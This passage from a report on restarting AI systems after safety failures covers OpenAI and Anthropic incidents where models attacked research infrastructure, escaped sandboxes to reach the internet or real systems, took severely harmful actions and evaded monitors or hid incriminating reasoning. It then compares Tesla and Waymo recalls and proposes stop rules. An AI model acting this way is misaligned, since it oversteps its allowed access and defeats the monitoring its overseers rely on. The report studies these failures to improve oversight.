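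| Reinforcement learning, after two weeks | A statement that it had hardened and attacked its research environments and extended monitoring, without results |
| The largest run, 28 August | A post four days later, which said that new safety and security requirements were in place and gave results of tests on Astra |

Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that on 18 August OpenAI had not yet released a full technical account of the breach, which made it hard to say whether the new protections were adequate. The two-week halt was already over, so outsiders were being asked to accept the protections without that account.

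The tests on Astra were much more specific. OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to check whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the exercise. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer refused an action at the start of a session, much as the invented company refuses a permission, and Astra never tried to get round the refusal.

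Sol's high failure rate is good evidence that the first test can provoke the behaviour, but OpenAI did not say how many times it ran either test. The results also concern Astra as it was then, whereas the restarted run was training future versions, and training can change the behaviour the test measured. Later that month OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was worse than its predecessor at staying within limits.

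The September incident tested the August fixes 23 days after the largest run restarted. OpenAI had designed its new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not, by itself, give access to the internet. Yet an agent reached the internet through a single service for looking up addresses. The monitoring raised an alert promptly, but staff let the run continue for hours, despite the 30-minute rule. The incident may not have involved the run that restarted on 28 August, but the monitoring requirement covered reinforcement learning with tools on all of OpenAI's strongest models.

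The August work had therefore improved detection, but it had not closed every route out or ensured that an alert led to a stop. A search for other services with the same weakness could have found the open route. An unannounced drill before the restart could have shown that staff were unsure when to stop a run. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after a second round of repairs.

### Anthropic's partial restart

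On 31 August, Anthropic reported which work had resumed after Claude models broke into real systems. Its internal cybersecurity evaluations, which it had stopped briefly, were running again. Outside evaluations of unreleased models had also resumed, after a halt that Reuters put at several weeks. Most reinforcement learning was running again, but some high-risk training environments remained paused pending manual review, and others pending an improved classifier.

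For its internal evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes. Outside evaluators had to agree to several precautions:

- check before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and have the model try to escape under close supervision;
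- confirm that the exercise can be solved, since agents often look for forbidden routes when it cannot;
- tell the model which systems it may attack, and phrase limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") instead of as facts that may turn out to be false;
- monitor the run continuously and end it if the model goes beyond its limits.

These measures closely match the failure. In the incidents, Claude had been told it had no internet access when it did, and nobody had told it which systems were off limits. Anthropic also said what the remaining training environments were waiting for, but gave no date or passing result. The August account included no detection rate for the new classifier.

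A later assessment by Anthropic supplied some of the missing evidence by simulating the main features of the worst incident. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. They acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true, so the result may overstate what they would do in a real system. The result still gives no reason to think the tendency has gone, and the restart depends mainly on containment.

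Anthropic reports that the new blocking monitors catch the behaviour reliably. Other monitors, which read the model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat everything in it as unreal. Since a model's explanation can mislead a monitor, a restart should depend on at least one monitor that evaluates only the model's actions.

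The first search for incidents was also incomplete. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering records for METR, it found transcripts that the scan had missed, which included a fourth incident from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents over an initial eight weeks, with access to staff. Ideally, the wider search comes before the restart, because the number of known failures affects the description of the trigger.

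### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Vehicle recalls show how a regulator judges a remedy while vehicles are in ordinary use. In a US recall, the manufacturer reports a defect and supplies a remedy, often a software update, and the vehicles usually stay on the road. If the defect seems to persist, NHTSA can open a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate.

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to pay attention. NHTSA had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a part. Tesla's update made warnings more prominent, monitored drivers more strictly in some situations, and suspended Autopilot for a week if a driver repeatedly ignored warnings. It also offered a simpler way to switch Autopilot on, to reduce confusion about which functions were active.

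NHTSA opened a query on 25 April 2024, after 20 crashes in cars that already had the update (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) divides the crashes into nine frontal collisions, six losses of control on slippery roads and five cases in which the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. The agency's original investigation had identified the same three types of crash.

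The agency also tested cars with and without the update while the camera that watches the driver was covered. It found no difference in when the warnings began, which suggests that at least this part of the remedy had no effect when the camera was covered. The equivalent for an AI system is to run the repaired and unrepaired versions through the same test.

Another part depended on the owner, because the simpler way to activate Autopilot was off by default on cars already sold, and a driver could turn it on or off, even while driving. An operator that relies on a setting like this has to keep checking that nobody has changed it.

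Twenty crashes are hard to interpret without knowing how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage on Autopilot, separately for cars with and without the update, and for the number of warnings shown. An AI developer should collect such figures from the first day of a restart, because they may be impossible to reconstruct later.

According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) had received the remedy by January 2026. This figure counts installations and does not show whether the remedy works. NHTSA does not appear to have closed its query.

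### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus showing flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. NHTSA began investigating Waymo on 17 October 2025, after one of its cars drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The company later explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that some cars had stopped or begun to stop, then moved off again before the bus switched off its signals.

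Waymo said it had updated the software by 17 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations that school year. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that one took place on 1 December, which was early evidence that the update was inadequate. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but called its fixes sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

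On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was loading children. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt. If the remedy changed only the driving software, it could not have prevented this failure, which began with a person's mistake. The remote assistant was part of the trigger situation, so a test of the remedy should have included one.

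NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026. It reported that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's cars had 10 incidents in 5,000 encounters with stopped buses before the update and 15 in 30,000 afterwards. Most of the incidents would have come after the update, even though the rate fell from 0.2% to 0.05%. Waymo's clean record has a similar weakness, because it includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and depends on someone noticing each violation and issuing a citation. Knowing the number of encounters would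 help with both problems.

The query was still at an early stage in November. The NTSB is investigating separately, and Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). Waymo's cars have continued to carry passengers in the meantime. A school district that sees repeated violations can report them and ask for a suspension, but in this case Waymo decided whether to stop.

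### Rules for stopping again

Before the restart, the operator should write the rules for stopping the system again, while nobody yet has a product launch or a recovering customer to protect. Four kinds of event should stop the system or the affected part of it.

The clearest reason to stop again is a recurrence. If the hypothetical agent gets round another refusal and the action takes effect, the company should stop every copy of that version, including those in offices with no failures. All the copies run the same model, and the filter meant to contain it has also failed. The restart conditions then apply again from the beginning, with the new case added to the description of the failure.

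A near miss of the same kind needs a more careful rule, because the conditions already allow a few blocked attempts. If the filter blocks an attempt by a route that had been tested, the company can count it towards the limit for that step. The company should stop at once if the agent tries an untested route, or if only luck prevented harm. For example, the agent might get past the filter and fail only because its password happened to expire the day before, in which case another password might work.

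Loss of monitoring is also a reason to stop, and a monitor can become less useful while still running. OpenAI reported in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The model also sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when pushed to do so. The operator can check for such a decline by regularly testing the monitor on recorded failures it should catch, and stop the system if the monitor misses more than an agreed number. Operators may also be tempted to cut back on monitoring because of the computing it requires, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work its monitoring covers.

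Finally, a change can make the old evidence inapplicable. A new model or filter is an obvious example, and a new tool may offer a route that the testers never tried. New users can matter as much. Suppose the repaired agent breaks the rules after 0.5% of refusals, and the company gives it to a department that refuses permissions ten times as often. The rate of attempts in that department would be:

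4% × 0.5% = 0.02%

This equals the overall failure rate that led to the original pause, although the agent is no worse than before. The company should stop or postpone the changed use until it has repeated the relevant tests, while the old use continues.

### Who may stop the system

Stopping should require much less evidence than restarting. With the invented agent, a day's pause costs $10,000 and a failure costs everyone $240,000. If staff need a day to investigate an alert, and a real one left alone would lead to one failure, stopping is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is real exceeds:

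$10,000 ÷ $240,000 = about 4%

Most justified stops will therefore turn out to be false alarms. A company that criticises staff for each one will teach them to wait.

Anyone who operates or monitors the agent should be able to stop it without further approval. The manager of any department whose records the agent can open should also be able to do this, at least within that department. The software should stop the agent automatically if a serious alert remains unresolved after a fixed time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule relied on three teams to act. It would be clearer to name one person on each shift who must decide whether to stop the agent, with an automatic stop if that person does nothing.

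The same person should not be able to switch the agent back on alone. If the alert was false, a second person can confirm this from the records, write down the reason and let the step continue. If it was real or nobody can tell, the decision goes back to whoever judged the restart conditions.
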